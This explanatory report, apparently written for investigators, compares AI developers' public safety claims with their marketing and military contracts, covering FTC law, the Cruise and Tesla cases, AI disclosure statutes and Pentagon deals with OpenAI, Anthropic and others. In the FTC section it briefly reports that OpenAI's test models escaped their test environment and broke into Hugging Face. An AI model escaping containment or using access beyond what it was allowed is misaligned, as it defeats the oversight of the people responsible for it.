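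The FTC would then ask whether the claim is false or unsupported. When a company makes a factual claim about its product, it must already hold evidence for it, called substantiation. The rule goes back to a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article, explains that the FTC warned that a claim made without prior support would break the law whether or not it was true. Tarn had tested 15 of its 40 languages when it advertised 97% accuracy in all of them, so the claim was unsupported at the time, even if later tests show that the software reaches 97% in every language.

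How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. The law firm Davis+Gilbert lists six factors from the Pfizer case: the type of claim, the type of product, the benefits of a true claim, the harm from a false one, how easy the evidence is to get, and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable. Tarn would need strong evidence for its medication claim because an error could injure a patient and a test with bilingual nurses is affordable. Under the FTC's policy on substantiation, if an advertisement mentions or implies a particular kind of proof, such as a hospital trial, the company must have that proof.

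Finally, to count as deception, the claim must matter to the buyer's decision. Claims about performance and safety usually do, and FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, gives both as examples. The FTC does not have to prove that Tarn meant to deceive anyone or that any hospital believed the brochure.

Selling to hospitals rather than patients would not protect Tarn. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, a blog post from the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that many of the FTC's recent AI marketing cases involve claims made to other businesses, and that the same standards apply. The FTC has also charged suppliers that gave resellers deceptive sales material. A developer that writes a misleading slide deck can therefore be liable even if only its reseller shows the deck to customers.

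Puffery is praise so vague that the law does not treat it as a statement of fact. Calling a product "the translator nurses love" is puffery, but calling it "97% accurate" is a factual claim. Much of what developers tell the public about safety, such as that they "take safety seriously", is vague enough to qualify as puffery. According to Pao and colleagues, courts often treat general statements about safety, compliance or responsible governance as puffery.

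### Investors, government buyers and Europe

| Law | Whom it protects | What the accuser must show | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act (US) | Consumers and business customers | A material claim that is likely to mislead, or that lacks support | The FTC |
| Securities fraud rule 10b-5 (US) | People who buy or sell shares | A material falsehood or misleading omission, made knowingly or recklessly. Investors must also show that they relied on it and lost money because of it | The SEC and investors |
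| False Claims Act (US) | The federal government | A false claim for payment, made knowingly or recklessly, about something that mattered to the payment | The Justice Department and whistleblowers |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Consumers | A practice that is likely to deceive the average consumer and change their decision | National authorities, and others that national law allows |
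| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (UK) | Consumers | Much the same as in the EU | Mainly the Competition and Markets Authority, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover |

US state attorneys general enforce similar consumer protection laws, as Texas did against Pieces Technologies, a hospital software maker. Medical devices have their own promotion rules.

Investor law is harder to use than consumer law because the accuser has to show what the speaker knew, so internal test results, safety reports and evidence of who read them matter more. The False Claims Act also requires knowledge, though deliberately ignoring the truth is enough, and a company that loses can owe three times the government's losses. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government pays a claim despite knowing that a requirement has not been met, the payment is strong evidence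 that the requirement was not material. A contractor could therefore use its safety document in its defense, arguing that the agency had read the system card and bought the product anyway.

Under the EU's rules, accurate information can count as misleading if the overall presentation is likely to deceive, which resembles the FTC's net impression test. The rules also allow ordinary exaggeration that nobody would take literally. Authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims. But the directive in the table protects only consumers, so a hospital in France would have to rely on national law and a separate EU directive on misleading advertising to businesses. The UK also has separate rules for business customers.

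### Cruise and the meaning of "Level 4"

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In 2021 it was valued at about $30 billion, more than half of GM's market value. Investors sued both companies in December 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street. The investors alleged that executives had exaggerated what the technology could do and then misled the public about the crash.

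Judge Shalina Kumar ruled on the companies' request to dismiss the case in *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (FindLaw, 2025). At that stage a judge has to assume that the investors' allegations are true, so the opinion shows which claims were strong enough to continue and is not a finding of fraud. Kumar considered several kinds of statement separately:

| What executives said | Result in March 2025 | Reason |
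|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Dismissed | Investors would have understood that no safety driver was in the car, which was true |
| The cars kept "the human out of the loop" | Dismissed | Probably false, but the investors had not shown that the speaker knew it |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Continued against Cruise and two of its executives | The term has a technical definition that the cars allegedly failed to meet |
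| The cars were "safer than a human driver" | Dismissed | The investors gave no figures for human drivers |
| The business was ready to earn money | Continued | The companies challenged these claims too late |

The investors alleged that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per car and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar assumed this was true but still dismissed most of the "fully driverless" claims, because executives had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant a car with no driver inside, and Cruise had described its remote operators in a published safety report.

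"Level 4" comes from a scale of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering association. Within the conditions it was designed for, a Level 4 system must do all of the driving. If it can't continue, it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that remote staff directed the cars 2% to 4% of the time, and that cars regularly stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles and had to wait for employees to collect them. Kumar found that these allegations, if true, could mean the cars failed both requirements.

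Pao and colleagues write that Cruise argued that "fully driverless" and "Level 4" were interchangeable. According to the opinion, the investors argued this, because they wanted to use Cruise's explanation of one term to interpret the other. Kumar rejected that argument but accepted the investors' alternative, that "Level 4" meant what the engineering standard says.

Investors also had to show what the executives knew. Kumar dismissed the "Level 4" claims against GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and two colleagues because the investors had not shown that the three executives knew about the failures. The claims against Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer, Wayne West, continued because both men allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened. In an earlier case about Tesla, investors had failed to identify any document that would have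 shown Elon Musk that his claims were untrue. An investigator who obtains an internal safety report should therefore keep the distribution list.

The comparison with human drivers failed because the investors gave no rate of erratic driving for people in similar conditions. They had plenty of examples of erratic driving by Cruise cars, but the judge had nothing to compare them with.

### What Cruise said about the crash

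On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her. Vogt and other executives learned this within hours. But Cruise told the media that the taxi had stopped on impact, and circulated a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise told the public the full story on 24 October, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its permit.

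Pao and colleagues overstate the role of the reports to regulators when they say the court used them as a benchmark for Cruise's public statements. Nobody disputed that the statements were misleading, and the evidence that Vogt knew this came largely from a report that Cruise had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. According to that report, Vogt had insisted on approving every video and media statement. The regulatory record supported the inference that he knew, because Cruise had told some regulators the truth while withholding the full video from others. Kumar saw no legitimate reason to do that, and allowed the claims about the crash to continue against Vogt and Cruise.

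However, the law firm concluded that Cruise officials had not intentionally deceived regulators, although their first disclosures were inadequate (Fortune, 2024). Federal authorities treated Cruise more severely. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, the road safety agency, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Later that year, it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

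The investors' case has since narrowed. Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers, says that in February Kumar dismissed all remaining claims against GM and its officers. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports the same result and says the claims failed because GM and its executives had not made the statements still at issue, which were about Cruise being ready for business. An investigator comparing a parent company's safety claims with a subsidiary's or reseller's sales claims is likely to meet the same defence.

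Cruise and its former executives are still defendants. At the end of May 2026, the investors asked the judge to let them sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*. No court has decided whether anyone committed fraud.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla's case is closer to an ordinary mismatch between a safety document and an advertisement. Tesla told drivers in its manuals to supervise the car, while selling features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website. From May 2021, the site also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

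California's DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. At a hearing in July 2025, Tesla's lawyer said the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars needed supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). The judge, Juliet Cox, found the names misleading anyway and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

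California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the agency's final decision on 16 December. The agency adopted Cox's findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

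Tesla is now suing to overturn the finding, with no public report of a ruling by early December 2026. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV produced no evidence of confused customers, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings. The first argument would fail under the FTC's test, which requires only that a claim be likely to mislead, but the California court has to apply state law. The second argument is better, because a warning that every buyer sees before paying is much more useful than one in a manual.

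Disclosure helped Cruise but not Tesla. Cruise's explanation was consistent with its slogan, since a car can have no driver inside and still have help from a remote operator, whereas Tesla's warning contradicted the product's name. The audiences also differed, because investors in a large company can be expected to know more about its technology than someone buying a car. Investigators can use the first difference as a test by asking whether the safety warning, if printed directly beneath the sales claim, would explain the claim or contradict it.

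Customers have had more trouble than the DMV in challenging Tesla's claims. In 2025 a federal judge allowed thousands of California buyers to sue as a group over Tesla's statement that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. An appeals court reversed that decision on 16 October 2026 because the buyers could not show that every member of the group had been exposed to the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false. The buyers have asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

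The ruling is a good reason to record where a sales claim appeared, for how long, and whether it was on a page customers had to go through to pay. A sentence on the checkout page is easier to use in a group lawsuit than the same sentence in a blog post, though a regulator may be able to act on either.

### Laws that create records to compare

Until recently, developers chose what to publish about the safety of their models. Several laws now require them to produce records, some public and some confidential:

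| Law | Took effect | Public record | Confidential record |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A safety framework from large developers, and a transparency report for each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Information about training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material | None |
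| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework and a transparency report for each model, which can be a system card | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life, and regular summaries of catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 | A summary of training data | Technical documentation for regulators, and reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful models |

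California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban could apply to a sales deck because it is not limited to the documents the law requires. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is exempt.

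SB 53 is narrow, however. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A salesperson who said a model could never help with such a weapon might break this law. Tarn's false claim about medication instructions would not, because a wrong dose for one patient does not meet the definition.

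New York's law will require developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any important change within 30 days, with the reason for it. An investigator who finds a brochure from March can then check which promises were in force that month. Pao and colleagues say the law also prohibits materially false or misleading content in developers' reports to regulators.

The most useful EU document may be the non-public one that developers must give to companies building products on their models, with enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. It is a safety claim made to a customer who may also have the developer's sales deck, so a journalist could ask the customer for both. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission misleading information.

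Confidential reports will help regulators more than journalists, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The reports may still come out in lawsuits. Connecticut's new law requires large frontier developers to give their directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous warnings about catastrophic risk. Those summaries could also become evidence, since directors who had read one would find it hard to claim that they didn't know about the warnings.

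These laws also face legal challenges. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws in court. xAI has separately challenged AB 2013. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law, reasoning that customers could use the disclosures it requires to judge a model's quality. xAI appealed.

### What the FTC has ordered, and what companies owed

The FTC began a group of cases called "Operation AI Comply" in September 2024. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen further cases about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities in 2025. Six orders show how widely the penalties vary:

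| Company | Claim the FTC challenged | Amount ordered | Amount due |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could do the work of a human lawyer | $193,000 | $193,000 |
| Evolv | Its scanners would detect all weapons | None | None |
| accessiBe | Its AI tool would make any website meet accessibility standards | $1 million | $1 million |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | None | None |
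| Air AI | Buyers of its AI sales software could make large sums and get refunds | $18 million | A small part, because the FTC suspended the rest |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | "Active Listening" used AI to target people by their conversations | $930,000 | $930,000 |

Air AI accounts for $18 million of the roughly $20.1 million in these orders. When the FTC suspends a judgment, it is usually because the defendant can't pay, and the FTC can demand the full amount if the defendant lied about its finances. The $18 million figure is therefore a poor guide to how much money customers will get back.

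The two cases closest to a comparison of documents, Evolv and Workado, produced no payment. The main reason is probably a 2021 Supreme Court decision that stopped the FTC from using its usual method of recovering customers' money in federal court. The FTC can still use other methods, but they are slower or require that the company broke a specific rule. An order without a payment still has some force, because the FTC can seek a penalty for each violation.

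In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. The case, one of the agency's first five, concerned what customers might do with the product rather than what Rytr had told them about it. Cases about false sales claims seem likely to continue, since FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told the Senate in April 2026 that the agency would encourage the AI market by pursuing "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception".

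None of the six companies develops a leading AI model. Investors have also been bringing their own cases. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, 7% more than in 2024 and more than twice the number in 2023.

### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News) reported that the agency had opened the investigation that summer. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

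The FTC sent its subpoenas on 14 October. A spokesperson confirmed that they concerned potential consumer protection violations but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Most of what the public knows about their contents comes from one unnamed person, who told Axios that the FTC wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, planned to question executives, and would later send demands to outside AI organizations. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

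The FTC is still investigating and has not accused any of the companies of breaking the law or found that any did. It has not named the "other" companies or identified any statement that it considers deceptive. It requested marketing materials, so investigators may compare them with the records of safety incidents, but agencies often use broad subpoenas to request material that they never use. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

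It's also unclear whether the FTC is interested in AI companies' safety claims, their sales claims, or both. Walker reports that Ferguson accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. If he applied that view to the investigation, the agency might look for safety claims that exaggerate danger as well as sales claims that hide it. The FTC has not publicly confirmed this.

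In a separate, more specific lawsuit also filed on 14 October, a group of state attorneys general accused OpenAI of violating consumer protection laws by misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A court will have to decide whether the allegations are true.

### Do these cases punish candour?

A company that tests its product and publishes the failures looks less consistent than a competitor that publishes nothing, or only a general warning, because critics can quote the failures. If courts and journalists keep using system cards against the companies that write them, lawyers may advise those companies to test less, publish less, or replace figures with phrases like "may make mistakes".

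Some lawyers already advise companies to use vaguer language in public statements. Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical wording because a court is less likely to measure it against a technical definition. After Cruise, this is sensible advice for companies, but it makes precise claims harder to get. The advice does not show that developers have begun to disclose less.

Companies can also remove a mismatch by correcting the sales claim. Tarn could delete "with no checking" from its brochure and leave its system card alone. Vague marketing also puts a company at a disadvantage, because a hospital choosing between two products will want to know their error rates. And a company that stops testing can't safely keep its bold sales claims, because it couldn't substantiate them.

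Disclosing a product's limitations can also help a company in court, as Cruise's published account of its remote operators did. A developer can get similar protection if customers see the limitation at the same time as the promise.

The objection is most convincing for information that no law requires. A developer that voluntarily publishes an embarrassing error rate for a product that poses no catastrophic risk could stop at any time. If its marketing is also vague enough to be puffery, outsiders will have little to compare. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't solve this, because they concern catastrophic risks and leave developers to write their own frameworks.

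Regulators can reduce the incentive to stay silent by treating a company more leniently if it found the problem itself, published it and promptly corrected its marketing. Buyers can ask for error rates in the contract, so that a company that stays silent could lose the sale. Journalists who tabulate mismatches should also show how many of each company's sales claims had no published safety information to compare them with, because a table that counts only mismatches will favour the company that discloses least.

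## Defence procurement

The US military buys enough software to set its own terms, so the limits an AI developer publishes may differ from the limits in its military contracts. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, the Pentagon told its officials to buy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted by the blog longform.social. An investigator therefore has to find out which document governs a sale before comparing it with the developer's promises.

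### From the developer to the soldier

Military users often get a model through another company. Claude became the first frontier model on classified US networks through a partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. Each link in such a chain can have its own rules:

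| Link | What usually governs it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to direct customer | The developer's usage policy and terms of service, unless a contract changes them | Anyone |
| Developer to cloud company or reseller | A licence or distribution agreement | The two companies |
| Reseller to military buyer | The government contract and any usage policy it includes | The parties, and sometimes people who request the records |
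| Commander to soldier | Law, Pentagon directives and orders | Anyone for most directives, few people for orders |

A developer's usage ban binds military users only if every contract between them and the developer includes it. A reseller can also have a looser policy, as Microsoft did when it promoted OpenAI's models to the Pentagon.

### The Microsoft deck

In October 2023 the US Space Force held an "AI literacy" seminar in Los Angeles, where companies told military staff what they could offer. Nehemiah Kuhns, a Microsoft technology specialist, presented a deck titled "Generative AI with DoD Data". One slide listed "common" federal uses of OpenAI's models, including "Using the DALL-E models to create images to train battle management systems". Commanders use these systems to follow a fight and coordinate artillery, air strikes and troops.

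Alethia Labs, a nonprofit consultancy that helps the government buy technology, had left the seminar files on its public website. The journalist Jack Poulson found them and published an investigation in April 2024. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* described the Microsoft slides the same week.

The slide did not explain how the training would work. The Intercept thought Microsoft probably meant synthetic data, such as thousands of artificial aerial photographs of tank columns from which software could learn to recognize real ones. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, doubted this would work. She said models become less accurate when developers train them on AI-generated material, and that image generators could not even draw the right number of fingers.

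When Kuhns gave the presentation, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI removed those words in January 2024, so anyone comparing the slide with the policy posted online that April would have missed the clearest conflict. The newer policy still prohibited using the tools to develop weapons or injure people.

Microsoft replied that it had pitched the idea but that nobody had started using DALL-E for this purpose. It called the slide "an example of potential use cases" and did not explain why it had described them there as "common". Microsoft's account implies that the slide was misleading regardless of OpenAI's policy, because an officer who read it would think other agencies were already using DALL-E this way.

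OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeous, said the company had no part in Microsoft's presentation, had not discussed the uses it described with US defence agencies and had no evidence of such use. She also said OpenAI had sold nothing to the Defense Department. The Intercept reported that OpenAI gave its own presentation at the seminar, but this doesn't contradict her, since it may have covered other uses.

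Microsoft also said that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. Microsoft openly promotes military uses of its AI. OpenAI's ban and Microsoft's slide were therefore a scope mismatch rather than a contradiction. The ban covered OpenAI's own customers, but the public would probably have taken it to cover the technology wherever it was sold. To catch this kind of mismatch, an investigator can ask the developer whether its policy binds a particular reseller's customers, and ask the reseller for the policy that applied on the date of the pitch.

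### OpenAI's promise on autonomous weapons

By 2026 OpenAI was selling to the Pentagon directly. On 27 February it agreed to put its models on classified networks, hours after Anthropic's negotiations failed. The next day OpenAI published three "red lines" along with extracts from the contract. One red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The matching sentence in the contract is narrower:

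| Contract wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The system will not "independently direct" | The model could help direct a weapon if a person, or perhaps another program, also takes part |
| "autonomous weapons" | The extract has no definition, so a drone that picks its own target after a person launches it may or may not count |
| "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Where no rule requires human control, the ban does not apply |

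The last condition matters most. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main limit is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that requires such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise judgment without having control, for example by sending a drone into an area that contains only enemy tanks but not controlling which tank it hits. If the Pentagon reads its directive that way, OpenAI's contract may ban very little.

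The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI argues that this would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". But the only Pentagon policy with a date in the published extracts is the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing, and the ban itself refers to "Department policy" without a date. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent later changes to the policies. That is a fair reading of the extracts, though the unpublished parts could contain the protection OpenAI describes.

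OpenAI's red line on "high-stakes automated decisions" has the same weakness. The contract's restriction covers only decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing rules, so the Pentagon could automate an important decision that no rule reserves for a person.

All of these are scope mismatches, graded high severity because people could die. OpenAI could answer that a red line describes the combined effect of its contract and its technical controls, so the contract alone need not match it. That defence became harder to use in September, when OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the restrictions were "also reflected in our signed agreement" and listed them without the qualifiers. Evans was describing the contract itself, and its published wording does not support such a broad description.

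### OpenAI's promise on surveillance

OpenAI has published more than one version of its terms on surveillance:

| Statement | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Red line, 28 February | "No use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance" | Surveillance of one person or a small group |
| Contract, as published on 28 February | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" | Monitoring under any constraint, information that the government does not consider private, and whatever existing law allows |
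| First addition, 2 March | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons or nationals | Unintended surveillance, and activities that the Pentagon does not call surveillance |
| Second addition, 2 March | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired" personal information | Tracking that the Pentagon does not consider deliberate |

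The term "private information" left the biggest gap in the February wording. As Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* points out, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys smartphone location data in bulk and does not believe it needs a warrant. If data on sale to anyone isn't "private", the February ban would not cover it. An AI model could combine such records to work out where millions of people live, worship and protest. Axios noted that the February wording would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data available for use.

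OpenAI's executives had given the public a different impression. Asked about analysing commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Pentagon's own statements contradict that. Mulligan later conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying such data, but said the contract included a binding ban on mass domestic surveillance. She did not answer when Transformer asked where in the contract the ban appeared.

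The March additions improve the contract. They explicitly mention purchased data and drop the word "unconstrained". They also omit "mass", so in that respect the contract now goes further than the red line. But when OpenAI introduced the additions, it said its tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", leaving out the contract's qualifier "intentionally".

The word "intentionally" worries critics because an agency that intercepts a foreigner's messages also collects the replies of any American who writes back. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection, and the government has long maintained that it is legal. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept, in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, that the word was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, doubted that the Pentagon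 would regard compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic.

The qualifier has an innocent explanation. An agency that processes millions of foreign messages can't promise never to collect an American's by accident, and a contract that demanded this would quickly be breached. OpenAI and the Pentagon could have addressed this by requiring the agency to delete such material or by barring searches of it for Americans' names, but the published extracts contain neither rule.

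OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. If binding, this assurance would close much of the gap, but it isn't in the wording OpenAI quoted. Carson did not believe the contract included it, because it would keep the tools from analysts working on the war with Iran.

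### Whether technical controls close the gap

OpenAI argues that its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on three controls. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances also work alongside the government, and OpenAI's safety researchers are involved. OpenAI says it has not supplied models with the "guardrails off", but a contract document released in September, which both parties disputed, called for models with "minimal refusal rates".

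The cloud restriction is the strongest of these. A drone whose radio link is jammed can't reach a model in a data centre, so OpenAI's models could not run a weapon that has to work without a connection. OpenAI makes the broader claim that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning a model on the device, but that is true only of weapons that have to work offline. A model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to a connected drone. Whether OpenAI's classifiers would block this depends on their configuration, which OpenAI has not published.

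The safety stack may also conflict with the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted by Transformer, asked which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use. The answer depends on contract language that OpenAI and the Pentagon have not released. If the right to lawful use prevails, the Pentagon could demand that OpenAI remove the block. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke its terms, but a lawful use might not break them.

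The Intercept, citing a CNBC report, wrote that Altman told OpenAI employees in early March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology. OpenAI's engineers might see a misuse and object to it but be unable to stop it.

Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that OpenAI could resolve the doubts only by releasing the contract. Mulligan wrote that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". The Pentagon could reasonably keep secret which networks and missions the models support, but it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing whether the safety stack or the "lawful purposes" term takes priority.

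### Anthropic, Google and xAI

The same comparison gives different results for the other three developers that won Pentagon awards in July 2025:

| Developer | Public limit | Known military terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | "All lawful purposes", with qualified bans | Scope mismatch |
| Anthropic | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | It refused to sign without these limits | Consistent |
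| Google | AI "should not be used" for either "without appropriate human oversight" | "Lawful operational use", with the rest unpublished | Missing evidence |
| xAI | General usage policy, which may not apply to the military | "All lawful uses" | No reliable pair yet |

Anthropic kept to its stated limits at considerable cost. It argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. In late February, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so in March. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

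Anthropic's limits are also narrower than many people might assume, because they do not rule out helping a person choose targets. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in the bombardment of Iran, after Hegseth's ban. That would be consistent with the limits if people made the final decisions. On surveillance, Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under a foreign intelligence law, but not on commercial data about Americans, according to a *New York Times* account quoted by Transformer.

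The courts have split over the blacklisting, which Hegseth imposed under two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Seventeen former national security officials then urged the full court to rehear the case. It had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would.

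Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The court thus accepted that a buyer could reasonably treat a safety limit as a product defect. Developers that want military customers now have a reason to describe their limits more strictly in public than in their contracts.

*Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company was "committed to the private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This is much weaker than a red line because it describes what Google thinks people should do without saying what its contract forbids. It's also unclear whether the condition about human oversight applies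 to mass surveillance or only to autonomous weapons. More than 600 employees had urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025.

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, agreed on 23 February to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems for "all lawful uses". It did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract. An investigator could pair those terms with xAI's general usage policy, but would first have to establish that the policy applies to the Pentagon.

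On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop (2026) quoted the Pentagon's aim of making the US military "an AI-first fighting force". Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether OpenAI's had changed since 28 February. These questions remain unanswered, so the extracts published in February and March are evidence of what OpenAI agreed to at the time, but those terms may no longer apply.

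### What buyers can demand

Government buyers can ask for evidence that journalists never see. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda that set the general rules for civilian agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires testing and an impact assessment before they use it for high-impact decisions, such as who receives benefits. M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, so they don't govern the classified networks.

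The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, has proposed more specific terms. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have overridden any conflicting policy of the contractor or the company whose AI it supplied. Under its terms, the AI "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of either company's "discretionary policies". Contractors would not have had to retrain a model to comply, but a ban in a developer's usage policy would not have bound government users.

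After objections from the industry, the GSA published a revision in June 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two:

| Subject | First draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems generally | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors or where their use is incidental |
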